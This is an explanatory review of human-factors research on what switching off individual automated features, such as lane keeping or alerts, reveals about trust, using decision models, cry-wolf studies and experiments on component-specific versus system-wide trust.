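# What switching off individual automated features shows about trust in AI

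## What can switching off one function show about trust?

Many automated systems let users turn individual functions on and off. Selective disabling means switching off some of these functions, or persistently leaving them unused, while keeping the others. For example, a driver might switch off lane keeping assist, which steers or brakes to keep the car in its lane, but keep using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, are interested in these choices because settings are easier to record than trust.

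A driver's settings show which functions were running, but inferring trust from them takes several more steps. A driver might use adaptive cruise control on every motorway trip and keep lane keeping assist off. This driver may have watched both functions at work and found the first dependable and the second poor, in which case the settings would reflect well-judged trust. But the driver may instead think lane keeping works perfectly and hate the beep, or the car may have arrived with lane keeping off and the driver may never have opened the menu.

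### Trust and use

Most of the field works from a definition that the engineers Lee and See gave in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and switching off a function is a behaviour, so other factors can intervene between them. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation all affect what a person intends to do. People may also be unable to act on their intentions. For example, an operator may trust a controller and mean to use it, but not have time to set it up.

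Self-confidence is especially important because people deciding whether to use a function compare its ability with their own. Lee and See describe a study in which errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, who needed the aid less, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define "use" as the voluntary switching on or off of automation. They also supplied the standard terms for two kinds of error. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is leaving it unused when it would help. Both terms imply that the person chose wrongly, so a driver who has lane keeping off is a case of disuse only if it would have helped on the roads that driver travels. That depends on error rates and consequences, which a formal decision model can weigh but a settings menu does not contain. Disuse also does not always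 come from low trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces some of it to people who misjudge the automation's value, and some to people who never notice that they have a choice.

Parasuraman and Riley thought that trust, workload and risk could all influence use, but that interactions between them and large differences between individuals made use hard to predict. If trust doesn't reliably predict whether a person will switch a function off, then switching it off is poor evidence of how much they trust it.

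Lee and See use "reliance" for almost any use of automation. Research on warnings needs a narrower sense, and Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, also from 2004, distinguishes reliance from compliance. Compliance is acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance is doing nothing while the system is silent. For example, a lane departure warning alerts the driver but doesn't steer. A driver complies by correcting the wheel at each beep, and relies on the system by no longer watching the lane edge because no beep has sounded. After many false beeps, a driver may stop complying but still rely on the system, ignoring the next beep while counting on the system to beep when the car really drifts.

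### How well trust fits the function

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a machine's real abilities in several ways. The figures in the following examples are invented.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a function matches how well it works. Suppose lane keeping holds the car in its lane on 90 out of 100 bends. A driver who expects about 90 is well calibrated. A driver who expects 60 trusts it too little and is likely to leave it off when it would help. A driver who expects 100 may stop watching the road.

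Resolution is how strongly trust changes when reliability changes. Suppose a software update raises the number of bends a lane-keeping system handles successfully from 60 in 100 to 90, but a driver's estimate of that number rises only from 70 to 75. The driver's trust has low resolution, so the driver has gone from trusting the system too much to trusting it too little.

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust differs between the functions of one system. In a car whose cruise control copes with 98 situations in 100 and whose lane keeping copes with 70, a driver who rates both at 85 shows none. A driver who rates them at 98 and 70 shows a good deal. So does a driver who has them backwards, at 70 and 98, and whose trust fits neither function. A difference in trust can therefore be large and still be mistaken. (Whether people do form trust component by component, or judge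 the system as a whole, is a question for experiments.)

A driver's on-off setting shows, at best, whether their opinion of a function falls above or below some threshold. One driver may switch off lane keeping because they rate it at only 70, while another rates it at 95 but switches it off because they require 97 from anything that controls the steering. To assess calibration, a researcher must also know how well the function performs on that driver's roads, and assessing resolution requires the driver's choices from before and after a change in reliability.

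Whether someone has a function switched on or off can also exaggerate differences in trust. Lee and See point out that trust and use reinforce each other, because people learn about automation mostly by using it, and those who do not use it have little reason to trust it more. Two people who start with nearly the same opinion can end up at opposite extremes, one using full automation and the other doing everything manually.

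### Three kinds of record

Studies of selective use cover quite different acts, sometimes under a single name. In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 35 drivers in the United States who had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together for more than six months. They distinguish temporary disengagement from lasting disuse but call both "disuse", arguing that repeated disengagements may add up to abandonment. They may well be right, but the acts still differ in who chooses, how long the choice lasts and how hard it is to reverse, and those differences affect what one can infer.

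A function left switched off is the most durable record, because it can stay off for years if the car saves its settings. The driver, the manufacturer or the car's previous owner may have chosen that setting. A driver who knows which button to use may be able to turn the function back on with a single press.

The law can change what switching off a function shows about trust. The European Union's 2019 regulation on vehicle safety lets drivers switch off emergency braking and emergency lane keeping only one at a time, through a sequence of actions. Both functions must come back on whenever the driver starts the car, so the choice to switch one off lasts for one trip. Emergency lane keeping corrects the car's path only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires at least two deliberate actions,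 such as pressing and holding a button, to switch it off entirely. A driver who switches a function off every morning still objects to something. A driver who leaves it on may just want to avoid the effort of switching it off, and one who dislikes both functions may switch off only the worse one.

Another weakness of the off setting is that it may reflect an outdated opinion. Lee and See note that people can judge a function that acts for them, such as a pump controller, only while it is running. The same applies to lane keeping, so a driver who switched it off three years ago may be judging software that the manufacturer has since replaced.

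In a momentary takeover, a person takes back control from an active function for seconds or minutes without turning it off for good. This person is nearly always the driver, who decides on the spot and can usually undo the takeover by pressing a button. One of Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's interviewees explained that cruise control does not detect stop signs, so using it in town means braking by hand and then pressing a button to resume. Braking at the sign shows that the driver knows one thing the function cannot do, not that they distrust cruise control generally. Lee and See would call this temporal specificity, meaning trust that follows changes in what the automation can handle from one situation to the next. The same driver saw no sense in turning cruise control on at all on very short city blocks, so a driver can go from taking over briefly to not using a function without changing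 their opinion of it.

The rejection of a single alert or suggestion is the briefest record, since it covers one decision by the person at the screen about one case. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug and prescribes it anyway has overridden the alert. A programmer who passes over a suggested line of code lowers the assistant's acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepts. The function stays on after a rejection, so there is no setting to reverse, although a wrong prescription may do irreversible harm. The person at the screen may not be able to switch the function off. If a hospital decides which alerts its doctors see, a doctor who dismisses nearly all of them has not chosen to keep them, so the dismissals do not show a considered preference for leaving the alerts on.

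Logs of this kind also record whether people act on warnings (compliance) but not whether they depend on the system's silence (reliance). A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may still take the absence of an alert as a sign that a prescription is safe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that a record of agreement does not show whether the person followed the system or already held the same view. A programmer, for example, may accept a line that they were about to type.

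### Behaviour beside questionnaires

Asking people whether they trust a function also has problems. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones, and most studies use self-report. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found that the many existing questionnaires are unevenly validated and that researchers often write new ones, which makes results hard to compare. Some questionnaires also mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions to act, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026). People also misremember what they did, and Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios acknowledge that their interviewees' recollections may not match how they drove.

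Logging whether drivers switch off a feature avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) describes questionnaires as too intrusive for applied settings, whereas logging a setting does not interrupt the driver. The log also records a choice that has consequences, because drivers who switch off lane keeping have to do the steering themselves, while those who only say they distrust it do not.

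*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and use generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. Some experiments find that people's stated opinion of a decision aid closely matches their use of it, while others, collected in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), find that the two diverge. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students expressed low trust in AI answers, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily. They expressed high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The students thought the experts were more competent, but found the AI easier to deal with socially, and this mattered more in their choice of whom to consult.

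People do use systems they don't trust, but the opposite case matters more for understanding why they switch features off. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe a paradox in which people believe in a system's abilities but disengage it anyway because they feel responsible for the outcome. Behaviour alone cannot reveal such cases, which is a good reason to collect evidence of both trust and behaviour from the same people.

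### What a selective choice leaves open

A driver who turns off every aid in the car reveals little about trust, because that driver may distrust computers, love driving, resent the manufacturer or have borrowed the car for a day. A driver who keeps cruise control but turns off lane keeping reveals more, because we can compare two choices by the same person in the same car. A general dislike of automation would count against both functions, so it cannot by itself explain why the driver kept one. The explanation must involve a difference between the two functions or between the driver's experiences with them.

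Reliability is one such difference. There are at least five others:

- Lane keeping may annoy the driver with beeps and tugs at the wheel, even when every one of them is correct.
- The manufacturer may have shipped the car with cruise control easy to find and lane keeping off by default.
- Some drivers do not know that their car has lane keeping, or what it does.
- A driver may want to keep control of the steering, out of enjoyment or habit, and be happy to hand over the speed.
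- Someone who expects to answer for a crash, in law or in conscience, may want to make the steering decisions personally, however well the function would make them.

A driver can have any of these reasons without thinking that lane keeping works badly, but may also think so. Annoyance is the hardest to separate from that belief. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and a false alarm is both a nuisance and an error. The European Commission considered the same problem when writing its rules for emergency lane keeping. Drivers may lawfully cross dashed lines, and current technology struggles to tell whether they mean to. The Commission therefore required only a warning at dashed lines, not a steering correction, because needless interventions might lead drivers to switch the system off. A driver who switched it off for that reason would be irritated, but would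 also have correctly noticed that the system makes mistakes.

One way to separate annoyance from distrust is to remove the nuisance without changing the system's accuracy. European law makes this possible because it requires cars to let drivers easily mute the audible warnings without losing the rest of the function. A driver who mutes the warnings and then keeps lane keeping on was probably objecting to the noise. If the driver still turns lane keeping off, the noise was not the only problem, and distrust is one of several possible explanations.

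## When is switching a function off a sound judgement?

A function can work exactly as its maker intended and still be more trouble than it is worth. A simple decision model shows when this happens, and separates the part of the choice that concerns trust from the parts that don't. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that an alert is right. Its technical name is positive predictive value, the share of a system's alerts that are correct.
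- B is the benefit of heeding a true alert instead of ignoring it.
- C is the cost of heeding a false alert, such as braking hard for nothing.
- a is the cost of each interruption, which the user pays whether the alert is true or false.

The model fits warnings best, but it also covers a function that acts, if we count each correction of the steering as an alert.

### Heeding an alert and keeping the function

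Suppose a driver in thick fog hears a collision warning and can't see whether anything is ahead. Braking brings the benefit B with probability p and the loss C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pB − (1 − p)C more than ignoring the warning. The driver should brake if this value is positive, which is when p is greater than C/(B + C). The loss a from being interrupted doesn't affect this decision, because the warning has already sounded.

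About fifty years ago, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same formula with H in place of C.

In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) rearrange the rule for cases where nobody can put exact numbers on the harms. They start from p and calculate that acting makes sense only if B is more than (1 − p)/p times as large as C. In their hypothetical case, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing any. Treating her makes sense only if leaving her untreated is more than about 16 times as harmful as giving her needless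 antibiotics. They judge that it isn't, and recommend waiting.

On a clear road the driver can look up and check. If the driver can always tell true alerts from false ones this way, they gain B from every true alert and never lose C. They still lose a on every alert, which now includes the effort of looking. An average alert is worth pB − a, so the driver should keep the function on when pB is greater than a.

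The function is harder to justify if the user cannot check the alerts. If p is below C/(B + C), the user does best to ignore every alert. The alerts then only interrupt, so the user should switch them off however small a is.

The model does not include reliance. A driver who takes the system's silence to mean that nothing is wrong saves effort, which is another benefit of keeping the function on.

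### Why good detectors give mostly false alerts

Now suppose a hazard is present in 1 case out of 200, and a detector catches 95% of hazards but also sounds in 5% of harmless cases. In 20,000 cases, it will catch 95 of the 100 hazards and also sound in 995 of the 19,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of the 1,090 alerts are right, so p is about 8.7%.

The alerts are mostly false because harmless cases outnumber hazards by 199 to 1, not because the detector is bad. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) raised this problem for cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. If 1 case in 20 were hazardous, the same detector would give 950 true alerts and 950 false ones in 20,000 cases, and p would be 50%. Two drivers with identical cars can therefore give very different but accurate accounts of how often the warning is right.

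Designers usually make false alerts more common on purpose, by setting alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* says nearly all safety-related workplaces use this "fail-safe approach".

A user who checked all 1,090 alerts and dismissed exactly the false ones would override about 91% of them. The log would look like the record of someone who had given up on the system, but this user would have made no mistakes. (Hospital studies have found doctors ignoring even larger shares of alerts.)

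Whether this user should keep the function depends on B and a. Suppose B is 100 units, so that an average alert brings a benefit of about 8.7. If a, the burden of each interruption, is 5, the user gains an average of 3.7 per alert and should keep the function on, but if a is 10, the user loses an average of 1.3 and should switch it off. Over the 20,000 cases, the total benefit is 9,500, and the total burden is 5,450 when a is 5 and 10,900 when a is 10.

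The detector is equally reliable in both cases, and both users may know that 8.7% of its alerts are right. Their trust is then equal and well calibrated, but one keeps the function on and the other switches it off, perhaps because the second user has a louder beep or a busier job.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system in which 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each. That figure measures only time, and an alert that breaks a doctor's concentration may do much more harm than the loss of five seconds.

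Whether to switch a function off can also depend on whether the user can check its alerts. Suppose a user loses 20 by heeding a false alert. A user who can't check should heed an alert only if p is above 20/120, or about 17%, so at 8.7% this user should ignore them all and switch the function off. A user who can check each alert at a loss of 5 should keep the function on.

### What a disabled function reveals

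If people know about a function and deliberately disable it, we can infer that they expect its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits. Their choice reflects the function's net value to them, and trust is only one term in that value. Trust enters mainly through p, because people act on what they believe p to be. In the example where a is 5 and B is 100, a user who checks alerts and still switches the function off presumably thinks that fewer than 5% of them are right. But an observer can infer this only if they know a and B.

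An experiment in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* supports treating trust as one of several factors in how people respond to automation. Forty-four people flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 90% reliable in some sessions and 60% in others. They agreed with the more reliable system more often, but changes in trust accounted for only part of the difference. Trust did not explain the effect of reliability on how fast they responded.

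Switching a function off is a sound judgement if the user's estimates of p, B and a are close to the truth. Rare hazards make p hard to estimate. If 8.7% of alerts are right, the first ten will all be false for about 40% of users. Someone who gives up at that point has never seen the function succeed, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it never does. Rare hazards also make B hard to judge.

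People also don't decide exactly as the model recommends, so it is better as a standard for judging choices than as a way to predict them. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have rarely used the threshold rule because its answers seemed implausibly far from the points at which they treat. The theory behind the rule assumes that a person maximises average benefit. The researchers suggest that people often don't follow this theory, and that some patients weigh harms differently from benefits. A driver who hates being startled could likewise give a false alarm several times its normal weight.

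### The cry-wolf hypothesis

According to the cry-wolf hypothesis, people who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms or stop responding, and so miss some true ones. Researchers usually explain this by a loss of trust. The decision model offers another explanation, which is that people who cannot check an alert should ignore it if p is low enough.

Laboratory studies generally find the effect. In the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers that might hold a faulty product. In every group, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The number of faulty containers differed between groups, so that p was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7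 or 0.9. Students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, so B and C were equal and the model's threshold was 0.5.

Where the chance that an alarm was true (p) was 0.7 or 0.9, 16 of 21 students heeded nearly every alarm. Where p was 0.5 or lower, 16 of 35 students ignored nearly every alarm, three heeded nearly all of them and the other 16 heeded some and ignored others. When p is below 0.5, this mixed approach scores fewer points than ignoring every alarm. At a p of 0.3, for example, a student who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while one who heeds a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time. The groups with a low p also got more arithmetic done. Most of the students who ignored the alarms were therefore making the choice that scored the most points, whatever they felt about the system.

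In the second experiment, students could check each alarm against the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. The improvement held when the researchers then made checking more laborious, although adding another task did affect it.

A drop in compliance does not always make performance worse. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a steering task and an alert for nearby aircraft. In both experiments, the simple on-off alert was wrong for 20 of the 80 aircraft, with 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one experiment and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.

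Evidence from real workplaces is more mixed. Air traffic controllers receive conflict alerts when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar records of 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They found that 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond late. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

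This is good evidence that a false-alert rate of about half need not produce a cry-wolf effect among professionals. It is weaker evidence about worse systems, or about people who can't check the alerts. Controllers can check them against a radar display, much like the students who could check their alarms. If controllers have usually spotted a conflict before the alert, B is also small even for a true alert.

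Not responding to an alert is therefore poor evidence of distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for traffic between airports and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. But they based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so the figures aren't independent evidence that nuisance alerts cause controllers to stop responding.

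A West African system is a much more extreme case. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had experts review 315 conflict alerts from 11 months, and 313 were false. Most of these arose because the system had mistaken one aircraft for two. Of 26 controllers surveyed, seven said they simply inhibited the alarms, while the other 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it.

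Two of the 315 alerts were true, so checking every alert is worthwhile if the benefit of a true one is more than about 158 times the harm of an interruption. The benefit of preventing a collision is surely that large. However, these controllers also had more accurate alerts that warned them of conflicts earlier, so this last alert may have added little. The survey doesn't show whether the seven who inhibited it made a dangerous mistake or a sensible choice.

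Some of the clearest support for the hypothesis comes from hospitals. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects. Several studies linked frequent, unspecific alerts to weaker responses by staff, who sometimes deliberately disabled alarms.

*Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls the existence of the effect "still debatable" for weather warnings. It cites studies on both sides, including an experiment that found no evidence that fewer false alarms would significantly raise compliance.

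Driving studies disagree too. In experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning cues whether or not the cues were reliable, which a simple link between accuracy and compliance can't explain. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) tracked trust directly and found that it fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of false alarms but rose after 18.5%. Trust suffered more when an alarm failed to sound than when one sounded.

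False alarms can clearly make people respond less to alerts, but the size of the effect depends on how rare true alerts are, whether people can check them, and what else people have to do. In the decision model, roughly the same factors determine when ignoring alerts is the better choice, so a cry-wolf effect alone does not show that people trust the system less than it deserves.

### Comparisons that isolate trust

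To find out how much of a choice comes from trust, researchers have to keep the other factors constant. One way is to change the alert but not its accuracy, as muting a warning does. For example, a carmaker could give half its drivers a lane warning that beeps and the other half one that vibrates, with the same software triggering both. If more drivers switched off the beep, a difference in accuracy could not be the reason. The researchers should still ask both groups how often the warning was right, in case an irritating alert also seems less accurate.

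Wickens and Colcombe compared two equally accurate alerts, giving pilots a spoken alert in some sessions and a red border in others. In their first experiment, the pilots responded equally fast to both. But this result is about speed, and the pilots might still have preferred to switch one of the alerts off.

Researchers can also keep the alert the same and change its accuracy. A better detector usually gives fewer false alarms, so it also interrupts people less, but an experimenter can avoid this by keeping the number of alerts fixed. Suppose drivers get 100 alerts a month, of which nine are right before the change and 50 after it. Each alert is as annoying as before, so drivers who now leave the function on are responding to its accuracy. If their estimates of p have risen too, trust is a plausible reason. Drivers who had the function off would first need to use it for a trial period.

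A third comparison is between the same driver's choices for several functions whose reliability researchers have measured. Like any comparison within one car, it rules out a general dislike of automation as the explanation. Researchers should measure reliability on the roads that driver uses, since p depends on how common hazards are there. The functions will still differ in B and a, so this comparison is weaker than an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Researchers could strengthen it by improving only one function, then checking whether the driver changes only that function's setting.

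### Why averages can mislead

The easiest version of this last comparison uses averages. Researchers measure the reliability of several functions and correlate it with the share of users who leave each one on. The following table does this for 100 invented drivers. Sixty have never opened the settings menu and have everything on. Thirty leave on only the functions that meet their own standard of reliability, and ten leave on only the two least reliable functions.

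| Function | Reliability | On among the 60 who never opened the menu | On among the 30 who follow reliability | On among the 10 who do the opposite | Share of all drivers with it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 60% | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70% |
| Speed-sign reader | 70% | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Blind-spot warning | 80% | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 90% | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90% |

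The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line. Average reliability is 75%, and the four functions differ from it by −15, −5, 5 and 15 points. The average share left on is 80%, and the differences are −10, 0, 0 and 10. Multiplying each function's two differences together and adding the four products gives 300. The squared differences add up to 500 for reliability and 200 for the share left on. Dividing 300 by the square root of 500 × 200 gives a correlation of about 0.95.

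Only 30 of the 100 drivers match their choices to reliability, though the correlation looks like strong evidence that drivers in general do. The 60 who never opened the menu add the same number to every row, so they don't affect the correlation. For each of the ten contrary drivers, the correlation between reliability and having a function on is about −0.89, but the 30 outweigh them.

Averages hid a similar mixture of strategies in the chemical plant experiment. At the lower values of p, the average student seemed to heed alarms roughly in proportion to how often they were right, but when Manzey and colleagues looked at individuals, they found a split between strategies. Each student also worked with only one value of p, so the rise in responses from group to group doesn't show how any one student would have reacted to a change in p.

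Researchers should therefore compute the relationship separately for each person and report how many people show it. Even then, one set of choices is weak evidence, because a driver who switches off one of four functions at random will pick the least reliable one a quarter of the time. Following the same driver through several changes in reliability makes such a coincidence much less likely.

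## Do people trust each function separately or judge the system as a whole?

A driver who switches off lane keeping because they trust it less than cruise control has a separate opinion of each. Researchers call this component-specific trust, in which people judge each function by its own performance. Under system-wide trust, people judge all the functions together, so one function's failures change their trust in the others. A driver with system-wide trust may still switch off lane keeping and keep cruise control, but for some reason other than trusting one less than the other.

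### What happens when one function fails

Suppose a system has four functions. Three always work, and the fourth works 60% of the time. Someone with fully component-specific trust and plenty of experience will expect 100% from the first three and 60% from the fourth. Someone with fully system-wide trust will expect the average, 90%, from all four.

People can also fall in between, expecting perhaps 95% from the reliable functions and 70% from the faulty one. They can tell the functions apart, but the faulty one has still reduced their trust in the reliable ones somewhat. This loss is the pull-down effect. To detect it, researchers must compare trust in a reliable function when another function is faulty with trust in the same function when all the others work, because comparing ratings within one system shows only whether people tell its functions apart.

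It is sometimes sensible to distrust one function because another failed. If lane keeping and the speed-sign reader use the same camera, a driver who sees one fail in fog has reason to doubt the other. Distrusting a reliable function because another failed is clearly a mistake only if people had reason to think the two were independent, or had used the reliable one enough to know that it worked.

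### The pasteurisation plant

The first experiments found that people mostly trusted each component separately. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, choosing between manual and automatic control. According to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), the plant had three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. People's trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

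These operators also acted on their trust. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) built a statistical model from operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three controllers. But it also included a personal bias for each operator, which corresponded to that person's general attitude to automation, so trust explains only part of that variation.

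Muir and Moray reported two more experiments with a simulated plant in 1996. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a replication by a different Lee (2020), describes the plant. A pump sends raw milk to a heater. Milk between 70°C and 85°C goes on to the output vat, while a valve sends cooler milk back and hotter milk to waste. The automatic pump has to deliver the flow the operator requests and display the flow accurately, and either function can fail separately.

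Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. An operator who caught a pump displaying the wrong flow might therefore also doubt that it was delivering the right one, but would go on trusting other equipment. They also found that operators generally used the automation they trusted and did the job by hand where they distrusted it. This is some of the best experimental support for treating selective use as a sign of trust, although operators in a simulated plant don't face other influences on use, such as irritating beeps or forgotten factory settings.

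In the atlas of replications run by FORRT, an open-science network, the entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* lists Lee's 2021 replication of this work as failed. Lee describes a disagreement about how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that operators' trust first depended on faith in the machine's future behaviour, whereas Lee found that its perceived dependability mattered most throughout. Lee analysed only nine people and asked them only about the pump, so the replication didn't test whether distrust spreads to an independent component.

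### Gauges and the pull-down effect

In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), by contrast, participants seemed to combine their experience of two automated aids into one estimate of how reliable the system was. The 36 participants monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability.

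With only two gauges, a bad aid makes up half the system, so later experiments added more. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two of them. Rice and Geels used four gauges, gave participants no second task to distract them, and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Trust was still largely system-wide. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark then used eight gauges, with one aid that was either 70% or 100% reliable, and again found that people judged the aids as a group. False alarms spread distrust more than misses did.

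Even if people judged every aid by the system's average, one faulty aid would matter less in a larger system. If one aid works 70% of the time and the rest are perfect, the average is 85% with two aids, 92.5% with four and about 96% with eight. Someone who averaged over eight aids would therefore underrate each good one by only about four points. A faulty aid can lower trust in the others by an amount that is statistically clear but too small to make anyone switch off a function that works.

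Rice and colleagues also tested for the effect outside the simulator, using imagined failures. They asked 94 people online to picture a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and the others read about an uneventful trip. Both groups then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens. A second survey of 120 people used a false low-fuel warning in a rental car and measured trust in the car's cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both surveys, a failure lowered trust in the other devices as well as the faulty one.

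These respondents knew nothing about the reliability of the other devices. Their loss of trust in those devices could have been reasonable, because an airline that lets its oxygen masks fail may also neglect its landing gear. The result doesn't show that people ignore a function's own good record when they know about it.

The researchers also tested about a dozen personal characteristics. Only one, how negatively people felt about automated devices failing, predicted the loss of trust in the devices that hadn't failed. It explained 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. But respondents reported these feelings after reading about the failure and rating their trust, so their answers may partly reflect their reaction to it.

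### Feedback and appearance

If people judge functions together because they lose track of which one failed, feedback should help them judge each one separately. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, using four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often participants agreed with the aids showed that they still largely trusted or distrusted them as a group.

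Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes a similar test in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. The students could accept each identification or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. In half the conditions, students were told each drone's accuracy in advance and given feedback after every response.

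Without information about how well each drone performed, students with one faulty drone trusted all four about equally and checked each drone's photographs about equally often. They could discover errors only by looking at the photographs, so some may not have known which drone was at fault. With the information, their trust ratings came closer to each drone's real accuracy. Their performance improved much less, and Shaw concluded that even perfect knowledge of how well each drone performs may not prevent system-wide trust.

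Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, give a more negative account of what appears to be the same experiment. They stress that a faulty drone led informed students to rate the other drones as less trustworthy and spend more time checking them, even though those drones were always correct. Both accounts can be true, because informed students told the good drones from the bad one but still trusted the good ones less than they would have if all four had worked.

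Making the drones look different didn't lead people to judge them separately either. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Kluck and colleagues gave some participants four similar drones and others four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance were system-wide in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each aircraft as just another drone. That seems reasonable, since the drones all did the same job and their colour was unrelated to how well they did it.

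### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried giving each function a voice and a name. They analysed data from 82 students who used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. For each room, a student could move a slider or delegate the task to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the rest had a different one for each room. After each delegated task, the assistant reported whether it had set the lights correctly.

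The automation in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living room's reliability fell to 60% while the others stayed at 100%. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block of trials. The table shows the average ratings and the share of trials on which students delegated the task, in the first block and then the second.

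| Room | Reliability in second block | Trust, one voice | Trust, four voices | Use, one voice | Use, four voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 60% | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
| Bedroom | 100% | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 | 35% → 51% | 38% → 35% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 | 34% → 52% | 36% → 35% |
| Dining room | 100% | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 | 34% → 50% | 35% → 34% |

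Students lost trust in the living room with both four voices and one. With four voices, their trust in the other rooms didn't change significantly, but with one voice it rose by about 20 points instead of falling along with trust in the living room.

Lopez and colleagues still interpret the result as system-wide trust, because trust changed in rooms whose reliability had stayed the same. On this reading, the unreliable living room made the other rooms look better by comparison. They cite a 2008 study by Ross in which people also trusted a reliable aid more after seeing it beside an unreliable one.

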